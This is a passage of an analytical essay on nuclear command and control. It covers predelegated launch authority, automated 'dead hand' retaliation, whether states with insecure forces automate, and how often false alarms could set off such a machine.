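| Soviet attack on American forces overseas | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory |
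| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | The head of Strategic Air Command orders an attack on Soviet territory |

In the second and third cases, the commander first had to try to consult the president, making every effort consistent with preserving the command.

A radar warning alone was not enough to permit retaliation. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces instructions to Strategic Air Command from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. A nuclear attack had to have "in fact occurred", approved procedures had to confirm it, and the Joint Chiefs had to be out of contact. The department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* contains parallel instructions, which told the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

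Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording of the instructions so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Only six or seven commanders were to read them, and they could not pass the authority down without specific presidential approval. But the rules for forces overseas did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks, so the commander in Europe might have used nuclear weapons first. Authority over air-defence weapons was also dangerous, because American plans called for using thousands of them against Soviet bombers. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) makes this point in its title.

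Officers are little better than a machine if their orders leave them no discretion. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, notes that the original Furtherance instructions called for a nearly automatic full strike even if the attack was small or accidental. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told President Johnson, "This was dangerous," according to the meeting record published by the National Security Archive.

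Predelegation probably deterred less than it could have, because it was secret and the Soviet Union would have had to guess whether it existed. Johnson publicly denied in 1964 that any such authority existed, and the first published references date from the early 1980s.

### A general in the air

An officer with delegated authority also has to survive. From February 1961, the Looking Glass flights kept a general in the air at all times for more than 29 years. *The Airborne Command Post System* (Boensch, 2024) explains that an enemy therefore could not cut off orders to the forces just by destroying command posts on the ground. After a successful test in 1967, the aircraft could launch Minuteman missiles, but in peacetime their crews had no access to the armed missiles. An airborne crew could take control only after the missile crews on the ground had handed over access or died.

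Accounts differ on whether the general could order retaliation alone. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Doomsday Plane* (2021) reports that the general originally had legal authority to order nuclear counterstrikes if command on the ground was lost. U.S. Strategic Command's 2011 fact sheet, *E-6B Airborne Command Post (ABNCP)*, says that forces will act only in the "precise manner dictated by the president". The rules may have changed, or "dictated" may include instructions a president gave in advance.

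Little about present arrangements is public. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the military can overrule a president's order, and doubts about its legality are more likely to lead to consultation than refusal. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether predelegation had survived or whether plans for presidential succession had replaced it. The Congressional Research Service reports that in December 2025 the Air Force announced a meeting with industry about a successor to the present Looking Glass aircraft.

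Congress has declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026 a senior defence official reaffirmed that a human would stay in the loop, according to the online reference article *Nuclear command and control*. Neither statement covers who would decide if no president or successor were left.

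### Comparing an officer with a machine

**Survival of authority.** A machine can sit in a deep bunker for years, but several officers in different places can be just as hard to eliminate. Suppose each delegate has an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack, and a one-in-10,000 chance each year of successfully giving an unauthorised order. With the other three links at their baseline values, the results are:

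| Delegates | Chance that retaliation follows an attack | Chance of an unauthorised order each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 36% | 0.06% |
| 20 | 68% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 77% | 1% |

The machine in the earlier example gave 81 per cent, but even one delegate with poor odds of survival is enough to pass the 2 per cent threshold, and six pass it easily. Going from 20 delegates to 100 adds only nine percentage points of deterrence and makes an unauthorised order about five times as likely, so Eisenhower was sensible to keep his list short. This calculation fails if all the delegates work near the same target.

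Unlike a machine, an officer might hesitate to fire. But a British commander whose letter contains an order to retaliate would be obeying a lawful superior, which is easier than deciding alone to kill millions of people. Deterrence also needs only a small chance that the officer will fire.

Officers might use nuclear weapons without authorisation because they rebel, panic or misunderstand their orders. Requiring two officers to agree greatly reduces this risk if they judge independently. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. The requirement helps much less if one officer persuades the other. A machine has no motives of its own, but an intruder who deceives it does not have to persuade a second person as well.

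O'Brien argued in 2019 that automated systems already struggled with clear data and might do worse as an enemy destroyed their sensors and communications. AI has improved enormously since then, so human judgment has less of an advantage. Missing evidence is a harder problem, and it affects people too. O'Brien cites Kahn's comparison of wartime leaders to navigators using dead reckoning. Cut off from outside information, leaders work from what they knew before the crisis and whatever limited feedback they get. A submarine commander would be in much the same position. An AI could help by monitoring more broadcasts than the crew could, without having authority to fire.

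### When rulers distrust their officers

The case for a machine is strongest where a government cannot safely delegate. A dictator who gives a general the means to fire after the dictator's death also gives that general a powerful weapon for a coup. Sharing the authority among more generals makes decapitation harder but creates more potential plotters. A machine cannot plot a coup, which may be part of its appeal to a state such as North Korea, whose law calls for automatic nuclear strikes if an attack endangers its command system.

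An attacker could also bargain with the surviving officers, which it could not do with a machine. After killing the ruler, it could promise to spare them and their remaining cities if they held their fire. Officers who disliked the ruler might accept, and an attacker that expected this would have less to fear. In a country with such officers, the chance that a survivor decides to fire (W) might be close to zero.

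A ruler who automates retaliation still has to trust the people who maintain the machine, guard it and switch it on. Disloyal staff could disable it before a foreign attack or fake the conditions for a launch. A ruler mainly worried about a coup could instead use a machine to withhold launch authority from officers until an attack had happened, as Perimeter did with its bunker officers. That protects against officers launching too early, but they could still refuse to launch after an attack. The case for full automation therefore applies only to a ruler who expects such a refusal but trusts the people who run the machine.

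### Silence as an order to fire

A machine aboard a submarine could retaliate without a message from shore if it treated prolonged silence from home as the order to fire. If the boat and the machine each had a 95 per cent chance of working after an attack, retaliation would be about 90 per cent likely even with every leader and transmitter gone. No other form of automation solves the communication problem, but under this one a loss of communications would be enough to start a nuclear war.

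Silence is weak evidence of an attack because it has many other causes, including a faulty receiver, a damaged antenna, jamming or a software failure ashore. Suppose that on any patrol the chance of an attack that destroys the government is a = 1 in 10,000, and the chance of an ordinary loss of contact is f = 1 in 100. If engineers fix half the remaining ordinary faults each day, the probability that n days of silence mean an attack is

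a/(a + f × 2⁻ⁿ)

Now add a chance of 1 in 10,000 per patrol of a fault that nobody can fix until the boat comes home.

| Length of silence | Probability of attack, repairable faults only | With lasting faults added |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | 1% | 1% |
| 7 days | 56% | 36% |
| 14 days | 99% | 50% |

Waiting rules out short faults but not lasting ones, so the probability in the last column never rises above 50 per cent. A machine set to fire after two weeks would fire every time there was a lasting fault. Britain has kept a submarine on patrol continuously since 1969, or roughly 230 patrols if each lasts three months. At this invented fault rate, such a machine would have had about a 2 per cent chance of launching nuclear weapons because of a broken radio over those patrols.

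The real British system may be much more reliable. Gower reports that in more than 50 years it never failed to deliver a test firing message when required. But those tests were in peacetime. In a conventional war, an enemy might destroy radio masts or jam signals without intending a nuclear attack. Lost signals also wouldn't show who attacked, so someone would have to choose the machine's target in advance.

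A machine that fired when signals stopped would also restrict how the submarine could move. British boats are now normally at several days' notice to fire and need continuous reception only for part of a patrol. With the machine aboard, the crew would have to avoid any depth or manoeuvre that interrupted reception for too long.

A human commander can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the naval broadcast. If the naval receiver is silent but foreign stations are reporting football results, Britain has probably not been destroyed. The commander can also consider whether the boat left port during a crisis, and can delay the decision. As a last resort, the commander could break radio silence to ask, though this might reveal the boat's position.

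If commanders misread one lasting fault in 20 as an attack, the risk of mistaken retaliation over 230 patrols would fall from about 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, even if every letter said "retaliate". But they might misread a much larger share of faults in a crisis, when they already expect an attack and the same interference could affect several broadcasts at once. The letter can't correct the mistake, because its author assumed that the commander would open it only after Britain had been destroyed.

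## Do countries with less secure forces automate more?

If automation mainly helps countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate, those with the least secure forces should find it most tempting. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, predicts that, other things being equal, the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. This is a prediction about what governments do, so it could be right even if automation is a bad idea for every country.

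### A hypothesis from 2019

Horowitz first proposed the idea with Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, which dealt mostly with older, rule-based automation. Such systems are fast and don't get tired, but they often fail in situations their designers did not foresee. A country with a secure second strike gains little by accepting that risk, but one that expects to lose its weapons or command system might accept it. Such a country might automate its early warning or choice of targets, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that can stay out for months, or automate the launch itself.

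The three also applied the idea to errors in warning systems. A false positive is a report of an attack that isn't happening, and a false negative is a failure to notice a real one. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A country that could still retaliate after a surprise attack can tolerate a false negative, so it can require strong evidence before sounding an alarm. A country that would lose all its nuclear forces in such an attack has a reason to make its alarms more sensitive.

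In the 2026 version, which covers machine learning, Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, too little once it has disappointed them, and only later about as much as it deserves. A country with very safe submarines could therefore still take a dangerous risk in the first stage by overestimating the software. Horowitz also doubts that many states afraid of decapitation would fully automate even their early warning, since armed forces want to control their own weapons and increasingly know how algorithms fail. Horowitz calls whether confidence makes states more cautious "an empirical question".

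A state may lack confidence in its second strike because it doubts that its weapons would survive (S) or that anyone would be left to order their use (A), which are separate links among the four. Automation can compensate only for the second weakness, so fear of decapitation should predict automated retaliation better than fear of losing the weapons does.

### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea has come closer than any other government to announcing automated retaliation. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) describes a September 2022 law that reserves all decisions on nuclear use for Kim Jong Un. But if an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a predetermined plan. Davenport sees this as a warning against decapitation strikes, which American and South Korean forces have simulated in joint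 exercises.

North Korea's condition for retaliation is very broad. It requires neither a nuclear explosion nor Kim's death, whereas Perimeter required signs of a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the war room. A conventional missile attack on a headquarters could meet North Korea's condition, and perhaps a cyberattack could too.

The article on nuclear command in North Korea's revised constitution does not contain this clause, although several news outlets reported in May 2026 that the constitution now did. Sinkewicz (2026), in *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*, relayed a Telegraph report that the country must now retaliate with nuclear weapons if someone assassinates Kim. North Korea's parliament revised the constitution in March, and South Korea released a copy in early May. *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic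 Posture* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) prints the new Article 89 beside the older text. The new article does not include the word "automatically". It gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, a post Kim holds, and adds that the chairman "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation.

Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* that North Korea published the text of its revised constitution on 10 November. Cole (2026) reports in *North Korea drops new constitution* that the text matches the version South Korea had obtained. Cole lists Kim's greater power over nuclear forces among the main changes, but does not list an automatic strike.

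The May reports probably confused the constitution with the law. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* attributes the "automatically and immediately" wording to a "revised Article 3" of the nuclear policy law, but Article 3 of the 2022 law already contained that wording. It is unclear whether parliament also amended the law in 2026.

The confusion matters because the law requires a strike, while Article 89 lets Kim authorize others to order one.

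### Standing orders or a machine?

Even in the law, "automatic" probably doesn't mean that a computer fires the missiles. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, an analysis of the law on an American website about North Korea, compares five ways for Kim to make sure that his weapons could still be used without him:

| Model | What happens if Kim is killed or cut off | Main drawback for Kim |
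|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Officers carry out an order Kim prepared | The plan is inflexible, and killing Kim early may still prevent retaliation |
| Devolution | A named successor decides | The successor may become a rival, or may choose not to fire |
| Delegation | Officers settle the details of a strike Kim has already ordered | Kim may give the order too late or too early |
| Predelegation | Officers decide, within conditions Kim has set | Officers may fire by mistake, and Kim looks replaceable |
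| Hybrid | Officers control short-range weapons, and Kim keeps the long-range ones | A few elite units could still fire by mistake |

The law most resembles the first model. Kim would record or write an order when he feared an imminent attack and give it to commanders, who would fire whatever weapons they had left at targets chosen beforehand. The law also creates a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from the decision to its execution. That provision would be odd if a machine handled these steps, and the clause on automatic strikes mentions no sensors or computers. A closer parallel is the original version of Project Furtherance, the American plan under which officers were to carry out a full nuclear strike if the president was dead or missing.

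Standing orders can be nearly as dangerous as an automated system if officers obey them without thinking. But a person still has to conclude that the command system is in danger, and that person can call headquarters, wait an hour or refuse.

Analysts disagree about whether delegation is new. The Institute for the Study of War says North Korea had never mentioned it before 2026. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) in effect argues that Article 89 publicises plans that have probably existed for years and that the 2022 law already contained. But the earlier 38 North article found nothing in that law to suggest that Kim meant to pass launch authority to a successor. The quoted clauses support the earlier article, because carrying out a dead leader's order is different from having the authority to decide. Secret plans could still have gone further than the law.

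North Korea fits Horowitz's hypothesis fairly well. Han (2026) estimates in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* that it had about 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026, with enough material for another 7 to 18 each year. Kim is spreading these weapons over more kinds of launcher, which makes them harder to destroy but also harder to command. South Korea openly plans precision strikes on the North's launchers and leaders. The greatest fear in this situation is losing Kim, and the clause on automatic strikes addresses that fear.

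The fear may have grown after a joint American and Israeli operation killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, earlier in 2026. The historian Andrei Lankov told The News International that "Iran was the wake-up call". The killing could help explain Article 89, but not a law more than three years older.

### Pakistan and India

Horowitz suggests that Pakistan might also find automation tempting. Its main rival, India, has much larger conventional forces. Pakistan has tested a nuclear-capable cruise missile for submarines but has no known nuclear patrols at sea. It also has very little warning time. A ballistic missile on its most efficient path takes about √(2R/g) to travel a short distance R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Islamabad and Delhi are nearly 700 km apart, so the flight would take a little over six minutes, plus about a minute for the rocket to burn. If short warning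 alone led to automation, we would expect to find it in South Asia first.

Pakistan's known response has been to build more weapons and keep people in charge of them. A committee of political and military leaders, the National Command Authority, controls their use, and a military staff manages them. Pakistan has also developed Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 to 70 km, to deter an Indian armoured advance. Outside analysts have worried that weapons so close to the front would push Pakistan towards predelegation, which means giving officers there the authority to launch in advance. Pakistani officials have insisted that control remains central. The dispute is about whether those officers would have too much authority and doesn't involve automated launch.

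India's force is not very secure either, since it has few missile submarines and no known continuous patrol. In its 2003 nuclear doctrine, India promised not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a chemical or biological attack, and reserved the decision to use them for civilian leaders. The government also announced that it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation, so its public plan for surviving a decapitation strike relies on other people to give the order rather than an automated system.

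Neither country is clear evidence for the hypothesis. Although both have reason to worry about a first strike, neither has publicly moved towards automated retaliation. But both keep their procedures secret, and Horowitz predicted only that such countries would be more tempted to automate, which an outsider can't observe.

### China's warning system

China fits the hypothesis less well, because it is moving towards launch on warning while its submarine force is becoming stronger. For decades it kept a small arsenal and planned to retaliate after an attack had landed. It has since built more than 300 missile silos, along with radars and satellites to detect incoming missiles. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe the goal as an "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning. Over the same period, China began keeping a missile submarine on near-continuous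 patrol.

The simplest explanation is that China's leaders are not yet confident in their submarines, which are noisier than American ones and mostly stay near home. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* draws on research from 2018 into Chinese fears of a surprise attack too hard to detect in time. Chinese officials, unlike American ones, worried more about missing a real attack than about false alarms, and they were investing in AI partly to help troops recognise an attack sooner. The hypothesis predicts this for a country unsure of its second strike.

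Such tools can also reinforce the fears that led a government to build them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to judge when American superiority would make a pre-emptive strike necessary. Intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that matched their leaders' suspicions, and its results then strengthened those suspicions.

But China's silos could also explain its change. A country that has built hundreds of them has a reason to want the option of firing early, however safe its submarines are. The United States has kept its own silo missiles ready for launch on warning for decades, despite having the world's most secure missile submarines. Under launch on warning, leaders also still decide whether to fire.

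### Promises to keep a human in control

The states with the most secure forces have made the clearest promises not to automate. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Horowitz cites it as evidence that all three have ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions, and adds China because of its November 2024 statement with the United States. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

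Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, recalled on ChinaTalk how the American promise began. A national commission on AI had recommended restrictions in 2021, and McGuire, then at the White House, suggested adopting one. Defence officials found the idea strange and asked why anyone would let AI make such a decision. This fits Horowitz's hypothesis, because officials in a country with secure forces did not want automation and so gave up almost nothing by making the promise.

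The Chinese statement is weaker. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, said American officials spent about two years seeking it and got the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting. "I wouldn't call it an agreement," Vaddi said, though he thought it showed that the two countries had the same intention.

In legislation, the US Congress has encouraged the Pentagon to use AI for tasks such as combining sensor data, provided this adds no risk to strategic forces. Vaddi thinks the legislation's principle of "positive human actions" could require a human decision by a regional commander as well as by the president.

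All these promises leave room for automated retaliation. McGuire insisted that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expected that once a nuclear war had begun, AI might make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. A machine that retaliated after the president's death would act in that situation. The Posture Review refers to decisions "by the President", so it does not clearly cover a case where no president is left to decide.

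These public promises are also unverified. No foreign inspector has checked who, or what, can send a launch order in any of these countries, and a government could change the software after an inspection anyway. In 1985, a researcher listing the countries with a system like Perimeter would have wrongly left out the Soviet Union, and would probably have done so until 1993.

Some experts want promises that others can check. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Horowitz proposes an agreement to keep a human in the loop for launches, which would cover dead-hand systems. He also notes that an international commission on military AI has suggested legally binding limits. But he expects countries with less secure forces to be the least willing to sign, so an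 agreement might attract mainly the governments least likely to automate.

### Other reasons to automate

Horowitz thinks autocracies could be more willing to accept dangerous uses of AI because they distrust their own soldiers, though they may hesitate at first to give power to machines. Kim has replaced senior officers far more often than his father or grandfather did, according to 38 North. *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (Oh, 2026) describes how the revised constitution demands unconditional obedience to Kim and removes parliament's power to recall him. Such a ruler has good reason to prefer standing orders to a named successor, however secure his missiles are. But Article 89 of the same constitution lets Kim delegate, so distrust can't be the only factor.

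**Trust in officers** can vary among autocracies and among democracies. McGuire used it to explain why Russia automated and the United States did not. It may also help explain the case of Pakistan, where the army has the main role in running the nuclear arsenal and has little reason to build a machine to replace its own officers.

A country that expects to lose a conventional war depends on nuclear weapons sooner, and its enemy may be able to kill its leaders without using nuclear weapons. Horowitz offers this conventional weakness as a reason for Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. The same reasoning applies strongly to North Korea.

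The United States can afford aircraft, satellites and transmitters that keep its leaders in contact with their forces. North Korea can't, but it can issue a standing order for almost nothing. Cost explains standing orders better than it explains a system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which needed sensors, bunkers and special rockets.

### What nine countries can prove

These explanations are hard to separate because the same countries tend to be insecure, conventionally weak and poor. A rough classification of the nine nuclear-armed states shows the problem:

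| Country | Missile submarine at sea nearly all the time | Autocracy | Conventionally weaker than main rival | Public evidence of automatic retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | No | None |
| Britain | Yes | No | No, with allies | None |
| France | Yes | No | No, with allies | None |
| China | Yes | Yes | Probably | None |
| Russia | Probably | Yes | Yes | Perimeter |
| India | No | No | Yes, against China | None |
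| Pakistan | No | Disputed | Yes | None |
| North Korea | No | Yes | Yes | 2022 law |
| Israel | Unknown | No | No | None |

If Perimeter and the North Korean law both count as automation, two of the nine nuclear-armed countries have automated. If chance alone decided which two, both would be among the three clear autocracies about 8 per cent of the time (3 of 36 possible pairs), and both would be among the five conventionally weaker countries about 28 per cent of the time (10 of 36).

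Security at sea explains automation less well. If Israel counts as lacking a constant patrol, four countries lack one, but only North Korea among them has automated. A split with one automating country in each group would occur by chance 56 per cent of the time. Even the result that best fits the hypothesis, with both automating countries among the four less secure ones, would occur by chance one time in six.

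Regime type fits best, but 8 per cent is weak evidence. Anyone who tries several explanations on the same nine countries has a fair chance of finding one that fits this well by accident. If Pakistan counts as an autocracy, the figure rises to 17 per cent.

The classification also counts Perimeter and the North Korean law as automated retaliation, although Perimeter probably left the decision to officers in a bunker and the North Korean law probably relies on officers too. If neither counts, no country is known to have automated retaliation, and there is no difference between countries to explain.

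Following one country over time would be a better test, because its regime and its rivals change more slowly than its weapons. According to one Soviet adviser, the military dropped the idea of an automatic trigger partly because better early warning and faster missiles had made it unnecessary, which supports the hypothesis. China may provide the next test. If its submarines become quieter and its leaders still rely more and more on automated warning, the need to protect hundreds of silos will be a more convincing explanation than a lack of confidence in the second strike.

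## Is the gain in credibility worth the risk of a false launch?

Even a government with good reason to fear decapitation should automate retaliation only if doing so would prevent more nuclear wars than it would start by mistake. The best evidence on mistakes is the history of false alarms, but those alarms came from systems that look for missiles in flight and leave the response to people. Perimeter required both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, and few false alarms could meet both conditions.

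### Five false alarms

| Alarm | Cause | Length | How officers recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | Software simulating a Soviet attack reached the live screens | About 6 minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| United States, 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put 2s in place of 0s in warning messages | 32 minutes | Sensors showed nothing, and the numbers made no sense |
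| United States, 6 June 1980 | The same fault | 17 minutes | The same signs |
| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | A new satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles | Some minutes | The duty officer thought five missiles too few for an attack |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket resembled a submarine-launched missile | About 5 minutes | Radar showed that it would land outside Russia |

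Sources disagree about how long the alarms lasted. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, thinks each probably lasted less than ten minutes, but the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, gives 32 minutes for 3 June. The six-minute figure for 1979 comes from Philips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*. But according to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD, the US–Canadian warning command, concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which implies a longer alarm.

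A machine that launched only after detecting explosions and losing contact with the country's leaders would not have fired during the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, because nothing exploded and the leaders' communications still worked. During the 1979 alarm, at least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president.

It was also true in 1995, although people still argue about how dangerous that alarm was. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Pavel Podvig rated the danger three out of ten and doubted that the alarm had reached President Yeltsin.

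The alarm of 3 June 1980 came closer in one respect, because a Pentagon screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had "already impacted", according to the memo to Carter. A machine with its own explosion sensors would have detected no explosions, but one that relied on the warning network might have registered an attack that had already landed. It would still have needed to lose contact with the leaders, which did not happen.

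So none of the five would have set off a well-designed machine. Waiting for an explosion is a good way to expose a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba would hit near Tampa at 9:02 a.m. They had confused a test tape with a real launch as a satellite came over the horizon. Philips recounts that nearby radars that could have corrected the mistake were not working, but nothing exploded at 9:02.

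### What could still set the machine off

The more relevant incidents are less famous, because they involved lost communications or false reports of explosions.

On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost every link to NORAD and to the three radar stations that watched for missiles. The links were supposed to be independent, but all of them ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews started their engines. A bomber already in the air near Greenland reached the radar stations by radio and reported that there had been no attack. Fryklund (1962) describes what seems to be the same alarm in *4-Minute Nightmare* and says it lasted four minutes.

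In the same year, the United States switched on a network of sensors that detected nuclear explosions. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm* explains that one purpose was to avoid launching missiles by mistake. During the great power cut of November 1965 in the north-eastern United States, sensors that lost contact should have shown yellow on the display, but wiring errors made two of them, in different cities, show red, which meant a nuclear explosion. A civil emergency command centre went on full alert, though the armed forces apparently did not. An automated system that trusted those sensors would have registered nuclear explosions in two cities, and a power cut can also cut off contact with leaders.

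Several other events could produce one or both of the conditions:

- **An accidental explosion.** In January 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed 7 miles from the American radar station at Thule, in Greenland. The conventional explosives in the weapons went off, and Philips believes that they could have caused a nuclear explosion. During the Cuban crisis, American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect a lost spy plane near Alaska, and any of the pilots could have fired one without asking.
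- **A terrorist bomb.** One bomb in a capital could destroy the leadership and its communications at the same time, so a single event could meet both conditions.
- **A natural event.** In February 2013 a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, with roughly 30 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. It produced a flash and a pressure wave but no nuclear radiation, so a machine that also checked for radiation would have ignored it. A solar storm can disrupt communications. The American Geophysical Union recounts in the AGU's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* that the Air Force mistook one for Soviet jamming and prepared its aircraft.
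- **Sabotage in a crisis.** Saboteurs or hackers could create both conditions. A conventional attack on command posts could also cut the links, leaving one explosion or faulty sensor to do the rest.

The risk that a terrorist bomb could trigger automated retaliation deserves more weight than it usually gets. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled how false warnings could lead the United States or Russia to fire. In their main case, ordinary false alarms serious enough to reach a leader were about 17 times as common as terrorist attacks that looked like a missile attack. But most ordinary false alarms would not trigger a machine that waits for explosions, whereas a terrorist bomb could.

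Designers could require several explosions in different places. That would rule out one terrorist bomb and most accidents, but it would also make the machine easier to defeat, since an attacker might destroy the capital and the sensors with fewer weapons than the required number of explosions. It also wouldn't protect against corrupted data like the false display of 3 June 1980, which would have passed a five-explosion test as easily as a one-explosion test.

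### Accidents that nobody designed

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not anticipate and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that nobody can intervene. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this idea to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

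The June 1980 alarms fit Perrow's theory well. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, so when the chip failed, a safety check turned into a warning of attack. Engineers added software after 3 June to catch the error, but it failed to do so on 6 June. Hart and Goldwater add in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the error came back while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the cause.

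In another case, in October 1962, an automatic link between alarms led to a mistaken order for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, in fact a bear, climbing a fence. He set off a sabotage alarm, which automatically set off alarms at other bases. At one base in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded as the order to take off. An officer drove a car towards the runway and signalled the fighters to stop.

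According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Sagan also argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. Such a coincidence was plausible. Hart and Goldwater attribute a separate high-level alert to four Soviet submarine missiles fired in a training exercise on 15 March 1980, only 80 days before the chip failed.

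Automated retaliation is tightly coupled by design. A waiting period loosens the coupling only if somebody can use the time to stop the launch, but the system launches because it can't reach the people who could stop it. Its parts could be simple, as its defenders propose, but it would have to work in a crisis or a war, when power, communications and sensors are more likely to fail together.

Perrow's theory is seriously limited, though, because it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often. It can't distinguish a machine that fails once in a century from one that fails once in a million years. No false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch, and Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to a launch in June 1980, because "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data. Their conclusion is reassuring about the system they examined, but it doesn't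 apply to a system with no people to evaluate the data.

People did not perform perfectly either. On 6 June, three days after the first failure, Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their bombers again and kept the alert going for 17 minutes, although starting the bombers' engines was easy to undo.

### Published estimates and their limits

Barrett and colleagues estimated the risk of a nuclear war starting because the United States or Russia fired on a false warning. In their model, false alarms arrive at random, at the rates recorded in the United States from 1977 to 1983. Some reach the leaders, who then fire with some probability. The median estimate was a 0.9 per cent chance of such a war each year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would believe a false warning only during a crisis, the median was 0.3 per cent and the range 0.001 to 5 per cent. They cite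 the engineer Martin Hellman's earlier estimate that the risk of nuclear war between the two countries from all causes was roughly 1 per cent a year.

The ranges are so wide partly because nobody knows how likely a leader is to fire on a convincing false warning. No leader is known to have done it. Barrett and colleagues therefore started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then adjusted for the cases in which leaders held back. After n such cases, this method gives an average probability of

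1/(n + 2)

Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case, the Norwegian rocket, which gives an average of one in three. If Podvig is right that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, there are no known cases and the average rises to one half. Evidence that the incident was less dangerous would therefore raise the estimate, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures. Barrett and colleagues say that some of their inputs are probably too high and that the model leaves out many ways for the system to fail, and they ask readers to give more weight to the ranges.

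These estimates describe people responding to warnings of missiles in flight, so they cannot serve as failure rates for a machine that waits for explosions. They do show that decades of experience can leave much uncertainty about the risk of a false launch.

### How rare would false launches have to be?

A simple calculation with invented figures gives a sense of the standard that an automated system would have to meet. Suppose an enemy is seriously tempted to attack once in 500 years, and automation cuts the chance of an attack on such an occasion by 5 percentage points. It then prevents

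1/500 × 0.05 = 1/10,000

attacks a year, or one in 10,000 years. If a false launch and a nuclear attack are equally bad, the machine is worth having only if it causes fewer than one false launch in 10,000 years.

A machine with a false-launch rate of one in 1,000 a year would have about a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war over 50 years. It would cause ten wars for every one it prevented, but its owners would probably never see a false launch during their careers.

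The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Serious temptation | Cut in the chance of attack | Break-even rate of false launch |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 500 years | 0.5 points | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Once in 500 years | 5 points | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Once in 50 years | 5 points | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Once in 500 years | 50 points | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Once in 50 years | 50 points | 1 in 100 years |

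The first row describes a country with many submarines at sea and a strong command system. The threat of human-ordered retaliation is usually enough to deter an attack on this country, so the machine rarely changes the attacker's decision. The last row describes a country that often faces war with an enemy who believes that killing one leader would prevent retaliation. For that country, even a fairly unreliable machine might be worth the risk of a false launch.

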